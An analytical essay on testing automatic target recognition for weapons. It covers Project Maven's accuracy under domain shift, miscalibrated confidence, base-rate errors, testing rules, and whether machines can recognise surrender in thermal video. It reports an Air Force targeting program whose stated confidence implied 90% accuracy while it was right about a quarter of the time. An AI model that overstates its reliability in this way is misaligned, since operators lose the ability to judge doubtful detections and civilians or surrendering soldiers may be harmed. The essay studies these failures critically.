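For 90% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.3 points, so a developer may report 90% plus or minus 0.6 points. This margin accounts only for chance in which images were included in the test. It does not account for a change of camera or weather, which can lower accuracy far more, as the two-camera comparison showed. Adding more images of the same kind narrows the margin but does not measure accuracy under those changed conditions.

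It is better to hold out whole conditions. A developer with recordings from five sites can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each site has been the test site once. Suppose the scores are 85, 80, 78, 60 and 42. Their average is 69, but the spread is more useful because it shows that a sixth site could score as low as the fifth. For predicting performance at a new site, the sample size is five, no matter how many frames each site supplied.

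Developers can also test a detector on a season or sensor that was held out of its training data. They can train it on winter recordings and test it on July ones, or leave out every image from one camera and test on those. Testing against an opponent's new ways of hiding vehicles is harder, because old recordings contain only the nets and decoys that the enemy has already used. In a tougher test, a second team gets the detector and has a few weeks to find ways of hiding vehicles from it.

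Holding out one condition at a time shows which changes reduce accuracy. Real deployments change several conditions at once, so the last test before use should too. That test should also use a site the developer has not used before, because comparing many versions of a detector on one site and keeping the best is, in effect, training on that site.

### Project Maven from 2017 to 2022

Target recognition has a long record of failing in conditions unlike those it was developed in. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), the algorithms of the 1980s and 1990s remained brittle and sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. The best-documented recent case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to find objects in drone video.

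Its software first went into use that December at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). After a few days it identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time, and this rose to around 80% after the team refined the software six times in about eight days. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the same region. But Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new location had more scrub or fewer buildings, and animals that some of the videos had lacked.

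This result is encouraging for a mild shift, but the figures come from the people who ran the project, and the article doesn't explain how they counted. If they tuned the software on video from that location and then tested it on more video from there, the 80% shows that it had adapted to one place.

Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gives a less flattering account in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. Kraus's (2026) review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, places the first deployment in Somalia, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it sometimes helped. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

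Somalia is not in the Middle East, so the two accounts may concern different sites. They could also both be true of one site. For example, if the software finds 80 of 100 objects in a video but also draws 90 boxes around rocks and shadows, it has identified 80% of the objects, and 53% of its detections are wrong.

Later moves reduced accuracy more. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. *The Economist*'s review of her book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), gives the starting accuracy as 70%, in Afghanistan.

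In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or identify objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they couldn't assess whether a strike had worked. Manson puts the detection scores at 10 to 30%. The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the companies that supplied the algorithms retrained them. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes calls to Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms overnight. The scores "started to come back up", but Manson told The Wire China that this took time, and she gives no final figure. The method also relied on a long line of enemy tanks in the open, and few opponents will expose their tanks this way.

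These cases support the Modern War Institute's (2026) view that algorithms are reliable only in conditions consistent with their training, although the first Maven software was still useful in its new surroundings, with 60% accuracy.

Picking the best of many algorithms can also inflate a score. According to *The Economist*'s review, Maven narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. The review does not explain how, but picking the best of so many is risky if they are all compared on the same small test. If 1,500 algorithms each had a true accuracy of 60% and were each tested on 200 images, the best score would typically be above 70% by chance.

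### Soldiers, Maven and snow

The most quoted comparison between Maven and people comes from Bloomberg. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, relays Bloomberg's figures: soldiers can correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, using various kinds of images, while Maven was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84% and 60% figures, but for "objects" rather than tanks. Both articles draw on Bloomberg, so they count as one piece of evidence.

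Neither article gives the number of images in the test or the soldiers' accuracy in snow. Without the soldiers' accuracy, it's impossible to tell how much of the drop came from unfamiliar images and how much from snow hiding the tanks. According to Manson's interview, the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

An average over all conditions can conceal the snow problem. If $w_c$ is the share of images recorded in condition $c$ and $A_c$ the accuracy in that condition, then

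$$A = \sum_c w_c A_c$$

Assume that Maven scores 60% on images without snow and 30% on images with it. If 5% of the images in a test set show snow, the overall score is 58.5%, close to the score without snow. In a winter when half the images show snow, the overall score would be 45%. A buyer therefore needs a separate score for each condition and an estimate of how often images will show snow in the field.

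Accuracy figures also leave out speed. In one case from *The Economist*'s review, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Maven detected him in less than a second on the same video. This is a single incident, and people probably remember it because it went well, but it shows how a faster detector could prevent a mistake even if it is less accurate than an analyst.

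### What is known about current systems

Maven's detections now feed Maven Smart System, which combines them with other intelligence and helps users choose a weapon. The system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. These figures measure output rather than accuracy. A team that handles 100 times as many detections per person has less time to check each one. Kraus mentions an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

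There is much less information on accuracy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's image-recognition models, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also begun to accredit such models against criteria for accuracy and reliability. No accuracy figure from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap between Maven and the soldiers has probably narrowed, but outsiders can't verify this.

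Figures for comparable systems don't help much. Ukraine says its system finds 70% of targets but gives no false-alarm rate, and the detectors that scored under 30 on the STORE videos were not trained on military data.

Recognition on board a weapon appears to lag behind. In March 2026 Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones that the United States is developing. The Maven team adapted algorithms meant for satellite images to run on a drone's camera and gave them large amounts of imagery of Chinese ships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, and officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in summer 2025. The demonstration showed that recognition is possible, but not how often it works. Manson also blames late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds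 of drone, so domain shift is only part of the explanation. She told The Wire China that on a boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking.

A strike can go wrong even when the recognition software works. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the 2026 strike on a school in Iran to failures in ageing target databases. A test that scores only the boxes drawn on images would not have revealed those failures.

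### Confidence that does not fall with accuracy

An accuracy of 30% is more dangerous when the detector's confidence stays high, because operators can't use it to identify doubtful detections. The US Air Force encountered this problem in a test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. An experimental program had trained on data from one sensor, which looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence implied an accuracy of 90%.

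In Simpson's account, the 90% is the program's own confidence on the new data, not an earlier test score. He doesn't give the number of images, and his "maybe" suggests the figure is rough. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show which change mattered most. In Inkawhich's radar tests, a steeper view lowered accuracy far more than a new frequency band did, which suggests the angle mattered most.

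A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Of all the boxes with a confidence of 80%, for example, 80% should be correct. To measure the mismatch, testers sort a model's answers into groups of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

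where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ the total. If every answer in Simpson's test had a confidence of 90%, the error would be 65 points.

Why does confidence stay high? Take a toy model that separates missiles from lorries by length alone. Lorries in its training data are about 6 metres long and missiles about 10, and the model computes

$$p(\text{missile}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-8)}}$$

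for an object of length $x$. A 10-metre missile gets 88%. An irrigation pipe of 14 metres is longer than anything in the training data, and it gets 99.8%. The formula raises the probability the further an object lies on the missile side of the dividing line, and nothing in it allows for the object being neither a missile nor a lorry. Large networks use many more features, but their last step is usually similar.

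The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the score by a number $T$ before converting it into a probability. Developers choose $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled images that the model did not train on. With $T = 2$ the missile gets 73% and the pipe still gets 95%. If the labelled images come from the old sensor, $T$ will be right for that sensor but may not be right for the new one. With only two classes, temperature scaling cannot reduce confidence in the chosen answer below 50%, so it could not match an accuracy of 25%.

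Checking a few answers from the new conditions can show whether a program is as accurate as it claims. If a program claims 90% accuracy and is right 90% of the time, the chance that five or fewer of ten randomly chosen answers are correct is about 0.2%. If it is right only 25% of the time, that chance is 98%. Ten independent checks would therefore almost certainly have exposed the problem in Simpson's test. Those checks take an afternoon on a test range, but at the front somebody would have to find out what each object really was.

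Calibration also concerns only what a detector reports, because an object it misses has no confidence score. A detector that misses most drones but is nearly always right about those it reports can therefore be perfectly calibrated.

### When valid targets are rare

Confidence in a classifier's alerts can be far too high even when the field images match the test images. Suppose that a classifier catches 95% of valid targets and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, and that 1 person in 100 in the area is a valid target. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 valid targets and 495 of the other 9,900 people. Only 95 of its 590 alerts, or 16%, would be right.

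In general, with a detection rate $s$, a false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $b$ of valid targets,

$$P(\text{valid target} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

| Valid targets in the area | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

If a developer calibrates a classifier on a test set with equal numbers of valid targets and other people, it could assign 95% confidence to alerts that are right 16% of the time in the field. This is label shift, a change in the proportions of the classes, and the confidence scores can be corrected if someone knows the proportions in the field.

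For 90% of alerts to be correct when 1 person in 100 is a valid target, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Even if the classifier raised no false alarms, testers would have to run it on about 2,800 people who are not valid targets to be 95% confident that the rate is low enough. They would need a similar number again for night, for smoke and for each new camera.

Degraded images lower the detection rate and raise the false alarm rate. If the classifier catches 60% of valid targets in haze and wrongly flags 10% of other people, under 6% of its alerts are correct. At the original error rates, a second check would raise the share of correct alerts from 16% to 78%, provided that its errors are independent of the first check's. An officer who taps "accept" every second or two is unlikely to be checking independently.

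Searching a large area causes the same problem for vehicles. Long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *The Economist*'s review. Over 400 square kilometres that is 4,000. If the area contained 100 vehicles and the software found 60 of them, about 1.5% of its detections would be real. (Operators can reduce the number by raising the confidence threshold, at the price of missing more vehicles.)

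### What the rules ask of testing

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It requires tests showing that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures, and further testing after software changes. It does not set a minimum accuracy or list snow, smoke or a failed sensor among the conditions to test. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it may not apply to software that only marks objects for analysts.

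*Realistic Operational Conditions*, general guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), requires operational tests under realistic conditions, with "adequate threat representation", before full-rate production. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* advises that a test plan stress a system to at least the limits of its mission profile. Whether a detector is tested in falling snow therefore depends largely on whether its profile includes snow. Tests held before mass production are also poorly suited to software that developers retrain overnight, as they did for Ukraine.

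The directive may soon require less testing, or may already do so. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks of a revision that compresses testing. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline fell in early September.

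Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Britain and Ukraine are members. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. The article does not prescribe tests or require states to publish their reviews, and it leaves open whether a retrained model counts as a new weapon.

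Neither rule explicitly requires a score for each kind of degraded image, but there is a good argument that both do so implicitly. To decide whether a weapon can lawfully be used at night, in smoke, among civilians, a reviewer needs to know how often it mistakes one object for another in those conditions, and a score from clear daylight doesn't measure that.

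## Recognising surrender, injury and civilian status

A detector can find every soldier in a thermal image without showing which ones it is lawful to attack. A soldier can surrender within seconds by dropping his rifle and raising his hands. The label "enemy soldier" is still correct, but the law now forbids attacking him.

### Whom an attacker must tell apart

The duty of distinction comes first in *Customary law rules*, a list of rules that bind the parties to a conflict by custom. The parties must always distinguish between civilians and combatants, and may direct attacks only at combatants. In wars between states, all members of the armed forces are combatants except medical and religious personnel, and everybody else is a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) points out. (Article 36 is a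 British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews.)

The law also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes soldiers who are in the enemy's power, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or are defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. They keep this protection as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. According to a commentary quoted by Case Matrix Network, the rule covers the time between laying down arms and becoming a prisoner of war.

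Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight (quoted in Robert Sparrow, *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, 2015). An attacker therefore can't excuse himself by saying he failed to notice a surrender. It is less clear how this applies to a poor sensor. If raised hands were invisible in the image, perhaps nobody could have been expected to recognise the surrender from it. But attackers must also do everything feasible to verify their targets, so they may still be responsible for choosing to attack with that sensor from that distance.

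The signs may also be false, so even a clearly visible one can leave doubt. *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 1977) prohibits perfidy, the killing, injuring or capturing of an enemy by feigning surrender, injury or civilian status.

### What the camera shows of each sign

The table gives estimates of what remains of the usual signs of surrender, injury and civilian status in images from the thermal camera whose pixels each cover 0.33 m at 2 km. The estimates are based on the size of each sign and on what a thermal camera records.

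| Sign | Thermal image, close up | Thermal image at 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| Raised hands | Visible, especially if the hands are bare | One or two extra pixels of height |
| Dropped rifle | Visible if it is warmer or colder than the ground | Under 3 pixels long and a fraction of a pixel wide |
| White cloth | A patch without colour, often near air temperature | One or two pixels |
| Lying down | Visible | About 5 pixels long and one or two wide |
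| Red cross on an armband | Usually invisible | Less than one pixel |
| Uniform or civilian clothes | Outline of a helmet or pack, no colours | Almost nothing |

The red cross, like other coloured markings, disappears in a thermal image. Adhesive tape that reflects thermal radiation can make it visible, according to the ICRC's *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, but this only helps people who have the tape.

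Raised hands are probably the best of these signs, but their visibility depends on the viewing angle. From directly overhead, raised arms point at the camera and almost merge with the head. From the side, a forearm 8 cm wide covers at least two pixels only within about 240 m of this camera. Where smoke reduces the contrast, thin shapes disappear first, so a detector may still find a man's body when it can no longer detect his arms.

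It is particularly hard to establish that someone is unarmed. Suppose an unidentified man is equally likely to be armed or unarmed, and that if he had a rifle, the camera would reveal it only 10% of the time at his distance. If the image shows no rifle, the probability that he is unarmed rises from 50% to $1/(1+0.9)$, or 53%. The image provides almost no evidence either way, so a program that reports "no weapon visible" as "unarmed" makes a claim that the image does not support.

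Posture is ambiguous even in a perfect image. *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) describes a video in which three soldiers, one of them wounded, leave a shelter with their hands up, take off their equipment and lie down in front of an armed ground robot. The robot's manufacturer published the video, and nobody has independently verified it. The surrender is apparent only from the sequence, because a single frame from the end would show three men lying on the ground near a military position, as they would if they were taking cover or aiming.

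### Gestures and actions in thermal video

The closest measurements concern household robots. *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (Hu and Chen, 2026) tested seven models on 865 thermal clips in which 20 volunteers performed 62 actions, from clapping to staggering. The models had to pick the action from 20 options. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

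Some of the confusions matter a good deal on a battlefield. Models mistook a stop gesture for lifting a hand, staggering for walking or turning, and pushing or punching somebody for conversation. Errors can also favour protecting people. "Waving" and "lifting a hand" were among the five most common wrong answers, so a system using such a model to look for surrender might often detect it where there was none.

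Raising the frame rate from 2 to 5 frames a second improved the scores of both models that Hu and Chen tested this way by about five percentage points, and raising it again to 10 added less than one point. Cropping the picture to the person added 2.7 points.

The gesture test had no matching colour video, so the thermal camera's share of the errors is unknown. Hu and Chen had both kinds of video for another 118 recordings, in which people sat on stools, used yoga mats and so on. The models recovered between 30% and 52% of the labelled events with thermal video, and on average 59% more events with colour. The loss from thermal video was therefore large in that test, though some of the gesture errors would presumably remain in colour.

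These tests were harder because none of the models had any extra training on the thermal recordings. Fine-tuning might help considerably, as it did with temperatures and counting. But the tests were also easier because the cameras were fixed and the volunteers were performing the action for the camera, often repeatedly. A frightened man seen from a moving drone would be much harder to read.

### Why surrender is hard to label

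Thermal datasets of people mostly show ordinary life. Shrivastava and colleagues recorded volunteers standing, sitting, walking and climbing stairs. *An LLM-Empowered Low-Resolution Vision System for On-Device Human Behavior Understanding* (2025) describes a lack of representative infrared recordings of human behaviour and presents its own set of 120 clips of ten people performing 12 daily actions. Public thermal or drone video with labels for surrender is hard to find and may not exist. Staged injuries are easier to record because rescue teams can film volunteers, but a volunteer wearing wound make-up has the body heat of a healthy person.

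It would also be worth filming volunteers surrendering, but the signs of surrender differ between forces and situations. According to Sparrow, tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. In Ukraine, soldiers have held written messages up to drone cameras, according to Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”*, which relays a Business Insider report. Footage in which every volunteer raises both hands would omit these signs, as well as people who can raise only one arm because the other is broken.

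*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) outlines a suitable training set, which would include combatants and non-combatants in many contexts, with equal shares of day and night data. It also suggests training the system to recognise people who are actively fighting and to treat everyone else as protected. This default is sensible because nobody could list every way of not fighting, but the system would still have to distinguish a soldier who is reloading from one who is surrendering.

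In real recordings, the drone operator's decision determines the label. If the operator holds fire and the soldier walks into captivity, the archive gains a confirmed surrender. If the operator fires, nobody learns whether the soldier meant to surrender. Suppose 100 soldiers try to surrender to drones and operators recognise 60 of the attempts. The other 40 may be recorded as successful strikes on combatants. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would score 100% on the archive but miss 40% of the surrenders. Those 40 would also be the least clear cases, which a model most needs to learn from.

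Armies have their own reasons not to publish such footage. It can identify prisoners, whom the Geneva Conventions protect from public curiosity, and it would show an enemy which gestures stop a weapon from firing.

### The argument from perception

Critics of autonomous weapons have made an argument of this kind for years. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, doubted early on that robots could reliably separate civilians from combatants. Sparrow concentrates on surrender. Put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

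1. An attack on a person is lawful only if the attacker can judge whether that person is a civilian, is surrendering or is otherwise out of the fight.
2. This judgment depends on context, because the same movement can have several meanings.
3. An autonomous weapon has to get the context of the moment from its sensors.
4. The sensors often don't carry it.
5. The weapon therefore often cannot make the judgment, however well it reasons.

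Sparrow supports the second premise by analysing what surrender is. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting, to place himself under the enemy's control, and to signal this so clearly that ignoring the signal would be negligent. Recognising surrender therefore requires recognising intentions and, because of the risk of perfidy, telling real intentions from feigned ones. Sparrow thinks people are good at this because their ancestors gained an evolutionary advantage from guessing what others were about to do.

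A simple rule for identifying enemy soldiers can quickly fail without context. In one of his examples, Sparrow suggests that a robot might look for a heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. That could work against soldiers who are fighting, but a man who has just laid his rifle at his feet also fits the rule, as does a medic kneeling beside an armed casualty.

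The third premise is too strong as stated, since a weapon can also receive radio reports, maps and warnings that civilians are leaving a village. The fourth is an empirical claim whose truth depends on the sensor and the distance. It is often false at 50 m in daylight, but usually true of raised hands at 2 km in haze. Sparrow himself said in 2015, when object recognition was far weaker, that nothing in principle prevents a machine from recognising surrender. Reasoning and recognition in clear images have improved most since then, but those improvements don't affect the fourth premise.

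The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that applying the law to a decision to kill requires human judgment. If he is right, even a perfect sensor would not be enough. His criticism is independent of the argument from perception, which has to be judged on its own evidence.

### Humans, more sensors and more time

The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that robots should be compared with how soldiers actually behave in war, not with an ideal. He argues that if robots recognise surrender better than soldiers do, replacing the soldiers saves lives. Trabucco's *Beyond the Ban* likewise compares weapons with human soldiers instead of assessing the weapons alone. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) grants that current systems have "very real limitations" but describes the systems as a step towards less brutal warfare.

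People do misread drone video. In August 2021, American forces watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours, mistook its driver for a bomber and fired. The Pentagon admitted the next month that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. This is good evidence that human operators don't always work as a safeguard, but it is also a problem for the case for autonomous weapons. If people with years of experience can't tell an aid worker from a bomber in such video, one explanation is that the video doesn't contain enough information to distinguish them, which is the critics' fourth premise.

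Other cases show that video can convey a surrender very clearly. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes two Russian soldiers with their hands in the air who followed orders from ground robots and drones while the pilot sat miles away. In October 2026 Ukraine's army claimed to have captured more than 250 prisoners in an operation with remote-controlled ground robots, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026). A man facing a robot can turn towards its camera and exaggerate his gestures, and the pilot can move closer or wait. But a human pilot recognised the surrender, and people publish the surrenders that worked. There seems to be no count of those that operators missed.

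Defenders also say that a machine can wait. It has no life to protect, so it can accept a risk that a soldier could not. The research director of DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of armed robots, puts it bluntly in Antena 3's account: if a surrender turns out to be a trick, the worst outcome is some destroyed metal. How much waiting helps can be worked out. If each look at a person is $r$ times as likely when he is surrendering as when he isn't, and the looks are independent, the odds of surrender after $n$ looks are

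$$O_n = O_0\,r^n$$

If the initial chance of surrender is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each look multiplies the odds by $r = 1.5$, the chance passes 95% after 13 looks. If $r = 1$, because the image looks the same whether or not the man is surrendering, the chance stays at 10% however many looks there are. Waiting therefore helps if later images can distinguish the two cases better, for example because the man moves, the smoke clears or the drone gets closer. Extra sensors also help only if they can distinguish the two cases. Radar might pick up a rifle that a thermal camera can't, but a second sensor that also shows only a blob adds little.

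The optimistic claims have little evidence behind them. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) holds that AI could recognise protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and potentially people who are out of the fight, and calls these problems "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its example, a detector that finds red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military hospital, is at the easy end of that range. A thermal camera would not see an ordinary red cross.

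The gap is narrowing for temperature and counting, but the evidence for gestures is mixed. When Hu and Chen let the models decline to answer, Qwen3.6-27B named the right action in 51% of the clips. The later Qwen3.8-27B, which is the same size, did so in 42%, partly because it declined more often. Two models with extra training for robotics or the physical world were no better at recognising actions than the general model used as their reference.

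#### Operator or soldier

The choice of human comparison can decide the result. Let $A$ be the accuracy of a soldier on the spot, a remote operator or a machine with the operator's feed. Then

$$A_{\text{soldier}} - A_{\text{machine}} = (A_{\text{soldier}} - A_{\text{operator}}) + (A_{\text{operator}} - A_{\text{machine}})$$

In an invented example, a person at the scene scores 90%, a person using the remote feed scores 70%, and a machine using the same feed scores 65%. A defender of the machine could accurately cite its five-point gap with the person using the feed, while a critic could cite its 25-point gap with the person at the scene. Twenty of those 25 points come from the remote feed and would remain if a person made every decision.

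When deciding only whether to automate an existing drone, the right comparison is with a human operator watching the same feed. That comparison doesn't fit if the weapon lets an army attack where it would otherwise have sent soldiers or not attacked. A nearby soldier can shout an order and see whether the person obeys, but the soldier is also in danger and may shoot sooner. A fair trial would show the same staged scenes to the automated system, the operator and the soldier, and let each decline to fire. No such trial seems to be public.

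Sparrow distinguishes Arkin's standard from two stricter ones: what soldiers would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near-perfect recognition. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths should accept Arkin's standard, but someone who thinks a surrendering soldier has a right not to be attacked will want at least the reasonable-effort standard, because other soldiers' carelessness does not weaken that right.

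### Common sense from clear images

Benchmarks built on clear web images test whether a model draws the right conclusion from visible signs. Suppose a model reads the signs correctly with probability $q$ and then judges correctly with probability $k$, and that misread signs always lead to a wrong judgment. Its overall accuracy is $qk$, which is 45% when $q = 50\%$ and $k = 90\%$. Raising $k$ to 99%, an impressive gain on a common-sense benchmark, increases overall accuracy to 49.5%. Raising $q$ to 60% while keeping $k$ at 90% increases it to 54%.

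The assumption is a little harsh, since context can sometimes make up for a misread sign. A model might infer surrender from three men walking in single file towards enemy lines, even if their hands aren't visible. But the thermal tests give little reason to rely on this. When Hu and Chen let Qwen3.6-27B reason before answering, it changed 13 wrong answers to right and 30 right answers to wrong, and its accuracy fell by 5.9 points. A smaller model corrected 25 answers and spoiled 24. Some of the written reasoning included assumptions about unclear details.

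A model with good general knowledge has learned that men in trenches are usually fighting. If a man's hands aren't visible in the image, the model may label him as fighting by default, which is worrying because he could be surrendering.

A clear-image benchmark can still rule a model out, because a model that fails to recognise surrender in a sharp photograph is unlikely to recognise it in a blurred one. Passing is only weak evidence that the model can handle degraded images. Testers could learn more by giving the model each scene in three forms: clear video, degraded video, and a correct written list of the visible signs. If it judges well from the list but badly from the degraded video, the problem is in getting the signs from the video rather than in reasoning about them.

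### Holding fire when unsure

The natural safeguard is a rule that the weapon must not fire when it is unsure. The law already points that way for civilians, since Additional Protocol I requires an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian. As a calculation, a weapon should fire only if the probability $p$ that the target is lawful satisfies

$$p > \frac{c_w}{c_w + c_m}$$

where $c_w$ is the harm of a wrongful attack and $c_m$ the harm of sparing a lawful target. If the first is 19 times the second, the threshold is 95%. (Sparrow's strictest standard rejects this kind of trade-off.)

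The rule works only if the weapon can detect its own uncertainty, and confidence often stays high on unfamiliar images. Hu and Chen measured something similar by giving models the option "none of the listed actions / cannot determine" and telling them when to use it. They asked each question twice, once with the right action on the list and once without. The last column is calculated from their figures for both versions combined.

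| Model | Answered when the right action was listed | Declined when it was not | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.2% | 6.1% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.9% | 25.0% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 50.1% | 67.7% | 33% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 3.2% | 98.5% | 46% |

Qwen3.6-27B almost never declined to answer, so the rule would have almost no effect on a weapon that used it. RoboBrain2.5 nearly always declined, and most of its few answers were wrong. A weapon that used it would hardly ever fire. A numerical threshold might work better than a written instruction, but developers would have to set it using labelled examples of surrender, which they lack.

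If somebody solves this, the rule would spare many people whom a less cautious weapon would kill, especially in haze and darkness, where mistakes are most likely. But the weapon would also be least useful in those conditions. An enemy could protect his troops legally with smoke or illegally by feigning surrender. Sparrow expects that soldiers would signal surrender whenever they couldn't escape or defeat such a weapon, then resume fighting after it left. The problem is worse if the weapon can't take prisoners, because even soldiers who surrender sincerely may have nobody to take them into custody.

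Another option is to refer doubtful cases to a person. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018), which Sparrow helped to found, wants systems to delay where there is time so that a human can decide, and never to attack people autonomously. Sparrow sees two difficulties with requiring permission. A weapon that misclassifies a target with high confidence won't refer the case to a human unless it has to refer every case. Jamming can also cut the link to the human, and armies want autonomy for use in that situation.

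Troops could instead signal to the machine directly. *A next generation protective emblem* mentions lights, radio signals and radar beacons as ways to mark protected people and units, and Sparrow considers a "surrender beacon" on an agreed frequency. Beacons would suit ships and armoured vehicles, but irregular fighters are unlikely to carry them, a soldier may lose his, and a jammer may block the signal. If armies came to treat anyone without an active beacon as a target, people without one could no longer protect themselves by raising their hands.

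How much a weapon must recognise on its own also depends on the time between the last human check and the strike. It has little to recognise if a person checks the target just before launch and it strikes within seconds, but a weapon that loiters for hours and picks its own targets must do all the recognition itself. Sparrow thinks the most promising course is to confine such weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises, such as combat against submarines, aircraft and perhaps tanks. That would exclude their use against infantry in towns and jungle, where he expects both perception and interpreting context to be hardest.
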